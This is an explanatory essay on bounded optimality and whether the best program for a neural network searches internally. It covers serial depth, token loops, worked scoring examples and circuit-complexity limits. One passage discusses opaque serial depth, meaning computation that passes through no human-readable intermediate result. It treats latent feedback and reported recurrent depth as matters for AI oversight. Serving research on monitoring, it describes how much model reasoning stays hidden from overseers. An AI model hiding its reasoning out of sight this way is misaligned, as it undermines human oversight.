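# Whether the choice of machine determines if internal search is bounded-optimal

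## What is meant by machine, program and internal search

Bounded optimality is a standard for judging programs that run on limited hardware. A program meets it if no other program would do better on the same machine at the same task. Some programs search for what to do by generating several possible actions or plans, evaluating them and picking one. Others use stored rules to go directly from a situation to an action. For artificial neural networks, which kind of program does best may depend on what one counts as the machine.

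*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a network of the kind used in chatbots, trained only on board games in text form. In one chess position, the network first rates the legal moves directly and gives queen to d6 the highest rating. It then continues writing, taking its top three moves, following each line one step further, rating what it finds there and carrying those ratings back to the original moves. By the end of this text it has switched to queen takes g6, the only winning move. The weights, which are the numbers set in training, stay the same throughout. If a rule had forced the network to play its first choice, it would have missed the win.

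On *ChessArena* (2025), where language models play chess against one another, a model in "Bullet" mode must name its move with no intermediate reasoning, while in "Standard" mode it must reason in writing first. Whether the best possible weights would search is therefore a different question in each mode.

### The formal definition

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) splits an agent into an architecture and a program. The architecture M is a fixed interpreter. At each time step it takes the program l, the program's internal state and the agent's current perception, and returns a new internal state and an action. M can execute only finitely many instructions per step, so the action may be empty while a computation is still under way. The finite set of programs that M can run is called L_M.

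Running l on M in an environment E produces a history of events there. A utility function U scores that history, and the score is V(l, M, E). Where the agent may meet several environments, V is the average of the scores, weighted by how probable each environment is. Environment and utility function together make up the task environment. The bounded-optimal program is then

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L_M

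or, in words, the program with the highest score among those that M can run. Several programs may tie. M enters the formula twice, once in the list of candidates and once in the score, so a change of machine can change both.

The older ideal of perfect rationality ignores M and requires the best possible action at every instant. No real program can meet it outside trivial environments, because computing takes time. Calculative rationality is weaker and requires only that a program eventually return what would have been the right choice when it began to deliberate. Russell and Subramanian's example is a chess program that will choose the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. A bounded-optimal program, by contrast, does exist. For example, a personal computer with eight megabytes of program memory holds about 67 million bits, which allows 2 to the power of 67 million programs. A much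 smaller number of them play legal chess, and at least one of those must score best under tournament conditions, though Russell and Subramanian do not identify it.

The definition of l_opt does not specify how the program works. U is part of the designer's statement of the problem, and an agent need not contain any representation of it. Whether l_opt searches therefore has to be worked out for each M and each task environment.

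For a neural network, the machine M covers the architecture, the precision of the numbers and the steps the network may take, while the program l is the values of the weights. Schultz and colleagues' larger network has 2.7 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, the machine has 2 to the power of about 43 billion possible programs.

Speed matters too. Schultz and colleagues estimate their network at 2923 Elo, the usual chess rating, when it plays its top-rated move directly, and at 3209 when a separate search routine uses it to run 2,000 simulations before each move. They warn that the higher figure is inaccurate because the scale is for blitz chess and the searching version could not keep to blitz time limits. Russell and Subramanian would include those time limits in U. For neural networks, it is often simpler to treat a cap on steps as part of M, since the cap distinguishes one way of running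 a network from another.

### Layers, weights and serial steps

A neural network does simple arithmetic on numbers as they pass through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts the steps in a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, a multiplication and the simple function, because its four units work at the same time. The second takes 4, for a multiplication, two rounds of adding in pairs, and the function. The output takes 3. The network does 24 multiplications, but its serial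 depth, the length of the longest chain of operations that must come one after another, is 9. Doubling both hidden layers to eight units would raise the number of multiplications to 80 but the serial depth only to 11. Adding a third hidden layer of four units instead would add only 16 multiplications but raise the serial depth to 13.

Extra processors speed up the steps of a computation that can run at the same time, but not a chain of steps that each depend on the one before. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, illustrate this with Sudoku. A solver can fill many blanks in an easy puzzle independently, but has to work through a hard puzzle in order because its blanks depend on each other. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

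Most current language models, and some of the strongest chess networks, are transformers. A transformer treats its input as a row of positions and runs all of them through each layer in parallel. An operation called attention lets one position use information from others. BT4, the chess network examined in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), has 15 layers and 64 positions, one for each square of the board. Using one forward pass per move, it won all five games against a human player rated above 2100.

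In a language model, the positions hold tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each forward pass produces one new token, which the model reads as input on the next pass. Tokens that it writes before its answer are called reasoning tokens, or chain of thought. They add serial depth by carrying a result from the top layer back to the bottom, where it can go through all the layers again.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that the model keeps its internal states for earlier positions, but a layer can read only the ones that lower layers produced. Information from the top layers can return to lower layers only through the written token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model whose internal states each contain 2,048 numbers. The model has 151,936 possible tokens, so a token carries at most about 17 bits.

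### One set of weights on several machines

A network's weights do not determine how often it runs or what happens to its output, so the same weights can be a program for more than one machine. Liu and colleagues make this distinction in slightly different words, separating a transformer architecture on its own, which has a bounded number of serial steps, from the architecture together with a procedure for running it, which may have no such bound.

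| Machine | What stays fixed | What one chooses | What limits the serial steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single forward pass | Layers, their connections, numerical precision | Weights | Number of layers |
| Token loop | The same, plus the rule for picking tokens and a cap on their number | Weights | Layers times tokens written |
| Recurrent network | Layers, feedback connections, repeats per input | Weights | Repeats and inputs so far, multiplied by layers if the top feeds the bottom |
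| System with outside tools | Network architecture, tool code, a cap on calls | Weights, and sometimes the tool code | All calls to the network, plus the steps inside each tool |

The number of steps in a single forward pass depends mainly on the number of layers and only slightly on the input's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that each layer adds a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length and of the layer's width.

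Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, built chess players for the token loop. They started with small language models (5 million to 1 billion weights) trained to continue human games. They sampled several continuations of a position from such a model, merged those with the same first moves into a tree, and wrote the tree out branch by branch. They then trained models to write this kind of text and commit to the best line in it. No outside search routine runs during play, so the weights do any comparing of lines, one token at a time.

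A recurrent network passes its internal state to its next step without turning it into text. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) study one that plays a puzzle game in which boxes must be pushed onto targets and a wrong push can be irreversible. The network's three layers run three times before each move, and the top layer feeds the bottom one at every repeat, so each move gets nine layers' worth of serial computation, plus whatever the state carries over from earlier moves. The number of layers is multiplied by the number of repeats because the top layer feeds back to the bottom. In a plain stack of recurrent layers, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, each step in a chain of serial computation goes either up one layer or along to the next token, so the chain's length grows with the number of layers plus the number of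 tokens.

Real designs fall between the rows of the table. A looped transformer, or transformer with recurrent depth, sends data through some of its layers several times in one forward pass. Part of OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses this method (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*). According to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this, but said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. If that is right, Astra is a somewhat deeper version of the single-pass machine, and far from a network that recurs over thousands of steps.

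Wang and colleagues feed the whole top-layer state back in alongside the token, a method they call latent feedback. They ran the same weights with and without it, and the model did better with it on school mathematics and short programming tasks. Serial depth grows at the same rate in both cases, but with feedback more information can pass from one step to the next. This is a clear example of one program on two machines. It also shows that weights that can run on a machine may still perform poorly on it. An ordinary model has not been trained with such states in its input, so Wang and colleagues had to add the feedback during the later part of training.

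Researchers who want to oversee models also care how much of these machines' computation happens out of sight. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of steps that passes through no human-readable intermediate result. In an ordinary token loop, it stays near one forward pass, however long the text becomes. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose that outputs count as human-readable only if they started out as imitations of text, code or other media that people understand, with no new symbols added and no retraining that makes them encode something else. Latent feedback fails this test because the extra state it passes along is not text.

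When a network uses outside tools, ordinary software surrounds it. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) compares several ways of running a network from *Leela Chess Zero*, an open chess project. The part of the network that proposes moves earns a tournament rating of 2292 when it plays by itself. The rating is 2858 when Monte Carlo tree search, a routine that repeatedly extends promising lines of play, runs 400 simulations with the network before each move. The whole system searches, but whether the *program* does depends on whether the search routine counts as part of it. If the routine is fixed and only the weights vary, it belongs to the machine. If engineers can also rewrite the routine, it is part of the program, and the bounded-optimal program then includes the best routine along with the best weights.

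### Search, plans, heuristics and control

Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. They credit a network with a plan only if a simple statistical model can read the future actions off the network's internal state, and altering that state changes the plan to match. Search, which requires more, is a process that generates several plans, whole or partial, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. The evaluation may be rough and need not rest on an exact model of the world.

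A system can contain plans without searching. Taufeeque and colleagues found plans in the Sokoban network that passed their test, but they found no mechanism that compares several plans, though they have only low confidence that none exists. A chess opening book is a simpler example. It contains sequences many moves long, and following it involves no search.

An opening book is also a simple heuristic program, which maps situations to actions using stored rules or patterns, without comparing candidate actions. Heuristics can be much subtler than a table of moves. For example, a network trained on millions of games may respond to patterns that no one has named, yet never compare one line of play with another.

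Control also differs from search. A thermostat compares the current temperature with the target and switches the heating on or off to correct any error, but it doesn't generate alternatives and choose among them. Behaviour that steadily approaches a goal is therefore weak evidence of search.

Search is also a matter of degree, and a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before settling on one. The thermostat is at the low end of this scale, and A*, a path-finding algorithm that repeatedly extends the most promising of its partial routes, is near the high end. Chess programs vary widely on this scale. Schultz and colleagues say that their own tree search considers roughly 100 to 1,000 moves per decision, which they compare to human players, while DeepMind's AlphaZero runs about 10,000 simulations and traditional engines up to millions.

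The network's direct answer is a borderline case of search. The network rates the legal moves and picks the highest-rated one, which counts as a search over single actions under a broad definition. If candidates must be several moves long, it only begins to search when it starts writing out sequences of moves. Disputes about whether a network "really" searches can depend on which definition is used, so it helps to state how many candidates there are and how far ahead they reach.

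Whether a search counts as "internal" also depends on the choice of machine. Schultz and colleagues use "internal search" for a search that the model writes out as text, and "external search" for a tree search wrapped around the model. If the program is the weights and the machine is the token loop, the written search is internal, since the weights produce every step. If the machine is a single forward pass, only a comparison made within the layers would count as internal, and it would not appear in the text.

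### What is possible, what is best, what training finds

Three questions about search are easy to confuse. One is whether any weights would let BT4's 15 layers find every forced checkmate in five moves. This question is about what the machine can compute, and we can sometimes answer it mathematically, without training a model.

The question of bounded optimality is whether the weights that score best against a given field of opponents would compare lines of play inside those layers. The answer depends on the opponents as well as the layers. A machine that can run a small search may still play better when it uses the same layers to recognize patterns.

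Training changes the weights in small steps from some starting point and stops after a while, with no guarantee that it reaches l_opt. Arguments about mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that run an optimization process with an objective of their own, are mostly about which weights training reaches.

Evidence on one question only partly answers the others. If no weights can make a machine search to a given depth, then neither the best program nor the trained one searches to that depth. If a trained network does search, then its machine can support search. But if a trained network relies on heuristics, the best program, l_opt, may still search. The trained network's score is only a lower bound on the best score, and there is rarely any way to tell how much higher l_opt would score.

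## When search is the best program for a given machine

Nobody can identify l_opt for chess on a personal computer, but one can calculate it exactly for much simpler machines. Russell and Subramanian do this for an agent that makes one decision at a time and has a ready-made set of procedures for making it. Each procedure has a runtime t and a quality q, which is the average reward for acting immediately on its recommendation. A program is a list of procedures. The machine runs them in order and, when time runs out or the list ends, takes the action recommended by the highest-quality procedure it has completed.

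Only a procedure's quality and runtime matter here, so it can be a search or a heuristic. Russell and Subramanian do not use their results to compare the two. The comparisons below are inferences from their theorems, and the numbers in them are invented.

### Deadlines and time costs

Theorem 1 covers a deadline that the designer knows in advance. An action is worth the same at any time before the deadline and nothing after it. The best program then runs only the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time.

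Theorem 2 covers a fixed cost c per unit of time, as when someone keeps a taxi waiting. The best program is again a single procedure, this time the one with the highest q − ct.

A single forward pass resembles the deadline case. The network has a fixed number of layers whatever its weights are, and leaving some layers idle earns no reward. Reasoning tokens resemble the time-cost case if users pay for them or if training penalizes long answers. If the only limit is a cap on tokens, the token loop is another deadline case with a later deadline. One difference is that Russell and Subramanian's machine runs its procedures one after another, while a wide network can run several at once in the same layers.

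Research on language models now uses both forms. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025) describes reasoning either as getting the best result from a fixed compute budget or as maximizing performance plus a weighted term for efficiency, which replaces the hard limit with a price. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, define the utility of spending n tokens on a question as

Pr(correct | question, n) − λC(n)

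where C(n) is the cost of n tokens and λ sets how heavily that cost counts. If cost is proportional to length, this is Theorem 2's q − ct, with the chance of a correct answer as the quality.

The cost c can be an opportunity cost instead of money. In *R^3-Bench* (2026), several problems share one token budget, so tokens spent on one problem can't be used on the others. Here, c is the benefit those tokens would have had on the other problems.

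### A heuristic against a search

Suppose a machine can run two procedures, a heuristic with quality 0.6 that takes 1 step and a search with quality 0.9 that takes 10 steps.

The heuristic is the best program when the deadline allows 1 to 9 steps, and the search is best when it allows 10 or more. The change is abrupt because a ninth step does not improve the search's performance.

With a time penalty of c = 0.1 per step, the heuristic scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and the search scores 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1. A machine s times as fast divides both runtimes by s. The two programs tie at s = 3, and at s = 4 the search scores higher, 0.65 to 0.575. In general, the search scores higher when s exceeds c times the difference in runtime on the original machine, divided by the difference in quality. In this example, the threshold is 0.1 × 9 / 0.3 = 3.

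Cutting the cost per step to a third has the same effect on which program is best as tripling the machine's speed. But the cost is part of the task environment, not the machine. A company that lowers the price of tokens can therefore change which weights would be best for its customers without changing the architecture.

Weights that do well without a tight token limit can do badly under one. *Engagement Process* (2026) tests a language model whose training rewarded correct answers of up to 8,000 tokens, with no bonus for brevity. When asked to finish within 1,000 tokens, the model answered 78.6% of the problems correctly, but only 28.4% both correctly and within the limit. For a similar model trained with a 16,000-token limit, the figures were 78.2% and 3.7%.

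The example so far favours search on fast machines because it offers only one heuristic. A faster machine can also run better heuristics. Suppose there is a larger one, with quality 0.8 and a runtime of 4 steps. At a cost of 0.1 per original step, the scores are:

| Speed of machine | Small heuristic | Large heuristic | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
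| 3 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Search now matches the best heuristic only when the machine's speed reaches 6. If there were a heuristic with quality 0.9 and a runtime of 9 steps, search would not be best at any speed. So the theorems alone do not imply that more computation favours search. Whether it does also depends on how much accuracy each kind of program gains from extra steps in the particular task environment.

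The best program may also search only some of the time. Suppose that the small heuristic has quality 0.9 in the easy half of situations and 0.3 in the hard half, so its average is still 0.6. A program could run this heuristic first and then search only in the hard situations. Its quality would be 0.9 everywhere, and its average runtime would be 6 steps, with 1 step in easy situations and 11 in hard ones. At a speed of 3 it scores 0.70, better than anything in that row of the table. It scores higher than the small heuristic at speeds above about 1.7, whereas a program that always searches needs a much faster machine to do so.

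Wu and colleagues similarly conclude that a language model should keep writing as long as the next few tokens raise its chance of being right by more than the penalty for their length, which usually means writing more on hard questions. They trained models with a reward that discourages length on questions the model usually gets right and encourages longer correct answers on questions it usually gets wrong. Among models with 4 billion weights, those trained this way averaged 104 tokens per answer on simple word problems, compared with 803 for those rewarded only for correctness, and accuracy stayed at about 92.5%. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, length fell by only 8%, from 9,618 tokens to 8,863, and accuracy stayed at about 25.5%. Because the reward sometimes favors length, it is not simply accuracy minus a penalty for length, and the trained models may be far from the best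 possible weights. Still, length fell most on easy questions, as the stopping rule implies it should.

Deciding when to search also takes time, which the example above left out. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the ideal procedure, which is to estimate at each point how much each possible computation would improve the decision, subtract a penalty for the computation used, and stop when no computation has a positive net value. But Russell and Subramanian point out that making these estimates takes time, and that choosing computations is often harder than the original decision. This is one of their reasons for optimizing the program as a whole. A crude rule for when to search can be part of l_opt, despite its mistakes, if a better rule would take too long to apply.

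### When the deadline is uncertain

Under both theorems, the best program is a single procedure, but this changes if the deadline comes at a random time. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20 steps, and a signal tells the agent when it arrives. The small heuristic alone then scores 0.57, because it finishes before the deadline 95% of the time. The search alone scores 0.45. A program that runs the heuristic and then the search scores 0.705, because it has a rough answer after 1 step and a better one after 11. The best program here therefore contains both a search and a heuristic.

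Russell and Subramanian tested the value of such sequences in a simulated mail-sorting machine. A neural network reads the postcode on each letter, and the machine has to send the letter to a bin or reject it before the next one arrives. Letters come at random intervals. The designers can choose among 40 networks with runtimes spaced evenly from 1 to 40. A network with runtime t has an accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is about 59% for t = 1 and 93% for t = 3.

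The best single network and the best sequence of networks both scored highest at around 6 letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence scored about 7% higher than the single network, with no extra hardware. A short network early in the sequence has an answer ready if the next letter comes soon, so the machine rejects fewer letters. When Russell and Subramanian kept the average interval between letters at 20 seconds but made the intervals more variable, the sequence's lead grew.

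None of this involves search, since the networks only classify images. The machine and the pattern of deadlines alone determined which networks the best program runs and in what order. But the 7% figure depends on the accuracy curve, which Russell and Subramanian assumed rather than measured.

Language models can face random deadlines too, for instance when a busy service cuts reasoning short. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to handle this. They cut off its reasoning at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, made it answer from what it had written so far, and rewarded it for the answers at all four points. It outperformed a model with standard training on mathematics problems at every budget they tested. A version rewarded only at the full 8,000 tokens also beat the standard model,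 so some of the gain came from other changes to the training method. But at small budgets, the version that weighted all four points equally did best.

### Extra width and extra depth

Extra speed shortens every runtime, but extra width, like the extra processors in the Sudoku example, does not shorten a chain of dependent steps. If the 10 steps of the search form such a chain, a machine that can take only 8 serial steps cannot complete it, however wide the machine is.

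Suppose instead that the 10 steps evaluate 10 separate candidates, one per step. A wide machine can evaluate all of them at once. Picking the best of 10 by comparing them in pairs takes 4 more rounds, so the runtime falls from 10 steps to 5. If the deadline allows at least 5 steps, this search is the best program. With a penalty of 0.1 per step instead of a deadline, it overtakes the small heuristic at a speed of about 1.3, compared with 3 for the serial version.

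Most searches have both a serial and a parallel part. To look 10 moves ahead with 3 options at each move, a program has to consider 59,049 lines of play. It can follow all of them in parallel if the machine is wide enough, but following any one of them in the straightforward way still takes 10 steps in sequence.

Clever algorithms can sometimes shorten the serial part as well. In a 10 by 10 grid of open squares and walls, a winding corridor can run through 54 squares, so a search that spreads out from the start by one square per round needs 53 rounds to reach the end. A program could instead find the best routes of up to 2 moves between all pairs of squares, then join these into routes of up to 4 moves, then 8, and so on, which takes only 6 rounds. But there are 10,000 pairs of squares, and the program compares 100 possible halfway points for each pair, so every round takes a million comparisons.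 A wide, shallow machine might be able to run the doubling search even when it could not run the spreading one.

A machine too shallow to run any exact method may still do well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a problem can require a long chain of steps in the worst case while a parallel method handles most cases in practice, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. If long corridors are rare, a program that fails on all of them loses little on average.

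### Memory

A machine also limits how much a program can store. The 10-by-10 grid has 2^100 possible layouts of walls, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Suppose the start and the exit are always in the same places, and a program stores the best first move for each layout. With four directions, each entry takes 2 bits, so the table takes about 2.5 × 10^30 bits. The network with 2.7 billion weights from the earlier chess example holds about 4.3 × 10^10 bits. The table is more than 10^19 times too big for that network, and giving the program more time would not make it fit.

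An old argument for planning appears in *Universal Planning* (Ginsberg 1989). Ginsberg considers an agent with n yes-or-no sensors, and so 2^n possible situations. He counts the ways to assign actions to situations and the possible circuits of each size, and shows that a typical assignment needs a circuit with about 2^n logic gates. He concludes that an agent in a complex world has to work some things out as it goes.

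Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replies that the argument is about arbitrary assignments, and useful ones are not arbitrary. By the same reasoning, he says, vision would be impossible, since the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. His program Blockhead copies a stack of labelled blocks. With 45 blocks there are about 10^56 arrangements, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them with a control circuit of 152 gates. Without planning, it moves a few markers around the scene to find the next block it needs, clears away whatever is on top of it, and puts it in place. The comparison slightly overstates Blockhead's efficiency, because its visual system read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation. Blockhead also needs many small steps to copy a stack, so some machines with room for 152 gates would be too slow to use it.

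In the grid, too, compact programs other than search remain when the table fails. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) gives the example of mazes without loops, where an agent that always keeps to the left-hand wall eventually gets out. This rule takes almost no memory, and it scores as well as any search if the utility function rewards only getting out. Search has an advantage if the function rewards short routes, because the wall-follower loses points in every dead end it explores.

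Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, prove something more definite about time and memory together. They look for programs that take the current state of a planning problem and return the next action, and that always reach the goal if it can be reached. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no such program can be both small and fast for every planning problem in the language they use. ("Small" and "fast" here mean that size and runtime grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.)

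The task becomes easy if either limit is removed. With unlimited memory, a program can store the right action for every state in an enormous decision tree and look it up quickly. With unlimited time, a small planner can compute a shortest plan from scratch at every step and carry out its first action. The plan must be a shortest one because a planner that accepts any valid plan might turn a switch on, replan, turn it off again, and never reach the goal.

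The planner suits a machine with plenty of time but little memory, and stored answers suit one with plenty of memory but little time. Real networks are short of both, so their programs will sometimes fail on the hardest planning problems, though many task environments contain only easy ones. The theorem does not show which of these imperfect programs scores best.

### Ignoring constant speed-ups

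General statements about the best program would be of little use if every small change in speed could change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l meets it if, for some constant k, in all sufficiently complex environments, l running on a machine k times as fast as M scores at least as well as any other program running on M. The standard also has a version for machines with k times the memory, and one that uses average scores instead of worst cases.

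Under the average-score version, both programs in the original example qualify on the slowest machine. The heuristic qualifies because it is the best program there, with a score of 0.5, and the search qualifies because it reaches 0.5 on a machine 2.5 times as fast. On the machine with a speed of 4, only the search qualifies. It scores 0.65 there, and no speed-up can raise the heuristic's score above 0.6.

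Under the looser standard, one program can serve for many deadlines. Russell and Subramanian construct a program that runs the best program for a deadline of 1 time unit, then the best for 2, then 4, 8 and so on. By the time it has finished any of these, it has run for less than twice that program's time limit in total. Since the limits double, the first one long enough for any given deadline is less than twice that deadline. A machine 4 times as fast therefore makes up for the repetition, and the program need not know the deadline in advance. Chess programs that search 1 move deep, then 2, then 3 work on a similar principle.

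Russell and Subramanian speculate that asymptotically optimal designs will be stable over fairly wide changes in the machine's speed and size, provided it is neither very small nor so powerful that it can compute perfect decisions. If so, the choice between search and heuristics would not depend much on the exact machine.

The choice of machine still matters when the change is from fixed depth to depth that grows with the problem. Take a network with 100 serial steps and a task in which a problem of size n needs a chain of n dependent steps. On a machine k times as fast, the network has the equivalent of 100 × k steps, so for any constant k it fails once n is larger than that. A token loop that may write more tokens for larger problems has no such limit, so it is not equivalent to a single forward pass sped up by a constant factor. A program could therefore be asymptotically optimal for one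 of these machines and have no counterpart on the other. This is an inference from the definition, and it matters only for tasks that need chains that grow with n. Which tasks need them is a question for complexity theory.

Any token loop in actual use has a cap. With a cap of 10,000 tokens, the loop has about 10,000 times as many serial steps as a single pass, which is still a constant factor. But Russell and Subramanian say the looser standard is satisfactory only if the constant factor k is not enormous, and a factor of 10,000 would allow almost any slow program to qualify.

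### Programs that tie

V(l, M, E) depends only on behaviour, so two programs on the same machine that would always take the same actions at the same times get the same score, even if one searches and the other looks up stored answers.

A 3-by-3 grid, for example, has only 512 layouts of walls, so a table of best moves fits easily on almost any machine. The table performs as well as a search that always finds the shortest route in time, and both are bounded-optimal. On the 10-by-10 grid, the table no longer fits, so it is no longer a candidate.

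The claim that *some* best program searches is weaker than the claim that *every* best program does, and it is often true for trivial reasons. If a machine has steps and memory to spare, one can take its best heuristic program and add a small search whose result has no effect on the action. The new program contains a search and ties with the old one. Even if a search has to influence the action to count, a program that searches may tie with one that uses stored rules wherever the two choose the same action.

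The claim that every best program searches is much harder to establish, because one has to show that each non-searching program on the machine scores lower. This was easy in the worked example, which had only two or three programs to compare. For a real network, one would have to rule out far more than complete lookup tables. The opposite claim, that *no* best program searches, follows if every useful search is too slow or uses too many resources for the machine, as in the example at a speed of 1.

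Altair lists several theorems that one might hope to prove. The strongest would be that only a policy with the structure of an agent can perform optimally, where an agent has a model of the world, a planning module and a representation of values. He also suggests excluding lookup tables by limiting the length of the program, which amounts to choosing a machine with less memory. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* supports this approach: a table keeps growing as entries are added, even with the most efficient compression, so a program that computes the answers is eventually shorter.

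*Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* gives a partial result by a different argument. In a single finite environment, a large enough table can come arbitrarily close to the best score, so a high score there is not evidence of structure. The proof therefore uses a series of ever larger environments. A table with a default action for unlisted inputs eventually runs out of entries, and from then on its score grows no faster than that of a program that always takes the default action. A program whose score grows faster than that of every constant action therefore cannot be a table. If it is a finite-state machine, it must contain at least two separate loops that lead to different actions. But a machine can meet that condition without searching, for example by tracking only whether its input has an odd or even number of ones.

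## What complexity theory says about fixed depth and reasoning tokens

A program can tell whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s by reading it from left to right and switching its answer between "even" and "odd" at each 1. For 1,024 bits, this takes 1,024 steps in sequence. The program could also split the bits into pairs, work out the answer for every pair at once, then pair up those answers and repeat, which takes only 10 rounds. A task may therefore need fewer serial steps than the obvious method uses. Complexity theorists study how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires, and try to prove limits that hold for every possible method.

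### Circuits, depth and size

Complexity theorists use Boolean circuits to study serial steps. A circuit consists of gates joined by wires, without loops. Bits enter the circuit, each gate computes a simple function such as AND, OR or NOT, and the answer comes out. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so a general method is a family of circuits, one for each length n.

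Limiting a circuit's depth does little to restrict what it can compute unless its size is also limited. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a circuit of depth n can compute any function of n bits by containing a lookup table, but its size then grows exponentially with n. Theorists therefore usually require polynomial size, meaning that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

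TC0 is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits of constant depth can solve when their gates can take any number of inputs and include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. "Constant" means that the depth is the same for ten bits as for ten million. The odd-or-even problem is in TC0 because majority gates can count the ones in a string. For each number k up to the string's length n, one gate checks whether the string has at least k ones, and a few more layers check whether the total is odd. Without majority gates, the class is AC0, which mathematicians proved in the 1980s does not contain the odd-or-even problem.

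### What one forward pass can compute

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 in one forward pass. The proof assumes "log precision", which means that on an input of n tokens, the network's numbers have at most c log n bits for some constant c. For a million tokens, log n is about 20, which is roughly the number of bits a network needs to keep track of positions in its input.

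The proof replaces the network with a circuit one layer at a time. A number with c log n bits has only n^c possible values, so a lookup table of polynomial size can handle any operation on a few such numbers. Attention is harder because it adds up contributions from all n positions, but threshold circuits can do this addition in constant depth too. If the addition takes depth a, a network with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2a)d.

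Li and colleagues prove a tighter limit in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). If the number of bits of precision stays constant as the input grows, a single pass can solve only problems in AC0. Both limits hold for every setting of the weights, so they apply to the bounded-optimal program as well as to trained ones.

The tighter limit restricts search, and this result depends on no unproved assumption. A string of bits can be turned into a map with two rows of dots, where each bit sets the arrows for one step to the right. For a 0, the arrows go straight ahead in both rows, and for a 1, they cross to the other row. A path runs from the upper left to the upper right exactly when the number of ones is even. Anything that can decide whether one point is reachable from another can therefore solve the odd-or-even problem. Because the tighter limit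 rules this out for transformers with fixed depth and constant precision, no such transformer can decide in a single pass, for maps of every size, whether a route exists.

With log precision, the same conclusion is only a conjecture. Theorists usually illustrate the limits of TC0 with a task like following shuffled cups. Five different cups stand in a row, someone names n rearrangements, and the task is to give the final order. Pairing works here as well, because two successive rearrangements can be combined into one, so about log n rounds are enough. That puts the task in NC1, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve in depth proportional to log n using gates with at most two inputs. But nobody has found a constant-depth method, and if one exists, every problem in NC1 is in TC0.

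He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on this problem, using the 60 rearrangements that consist of an even number of swaps. Models that wrote down the running result after each rearrangement solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased what the models had written, accuracy fell to chance, 1 in 60. Models trained to answer at once did well on short lists, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. In models with more layers, the collapse came at greater lengths.

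### What written steps add

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it can write before answering. Their main construction simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token records one step of the Turing machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved.

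The hard part is working out what is on the tape, since the transformer has no tape. It can find its current place by adding up its past moves, and then look for the last token it wrote at that place. But attention computes averages, not sums, so place 3 shows up as 0.3 after 10 tokens and as 0.15 after 20. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by pairing each average with one divided by the number of tokens, which gives (0.3, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.05). These pairs point in the same direction, so the network's normalization step, which rescales lists of numbers to a standard length, makes them identical and allows the network to match them.

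With this method, t written tokens are enough to simulate t steps of a Turing machine. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for constant precision, where T tokens are enough to simulate any circuit with T gates. The internal state at each position must be wide enough to identify a gate, so its width grows with log n.

| Tokens written before the answer | Precision | What the machine can compute |
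|---|---|---|
| None | Constant | Only problems in AC0 |
| None | Log | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Log | Only problems solvable with about log n bits of working memory |
| About n | Log | At least everything a finite-state machine can do, including the cups |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Log | Exactly the problems in P |
| T | Constant | At least everything that circuits with T gates can compute |

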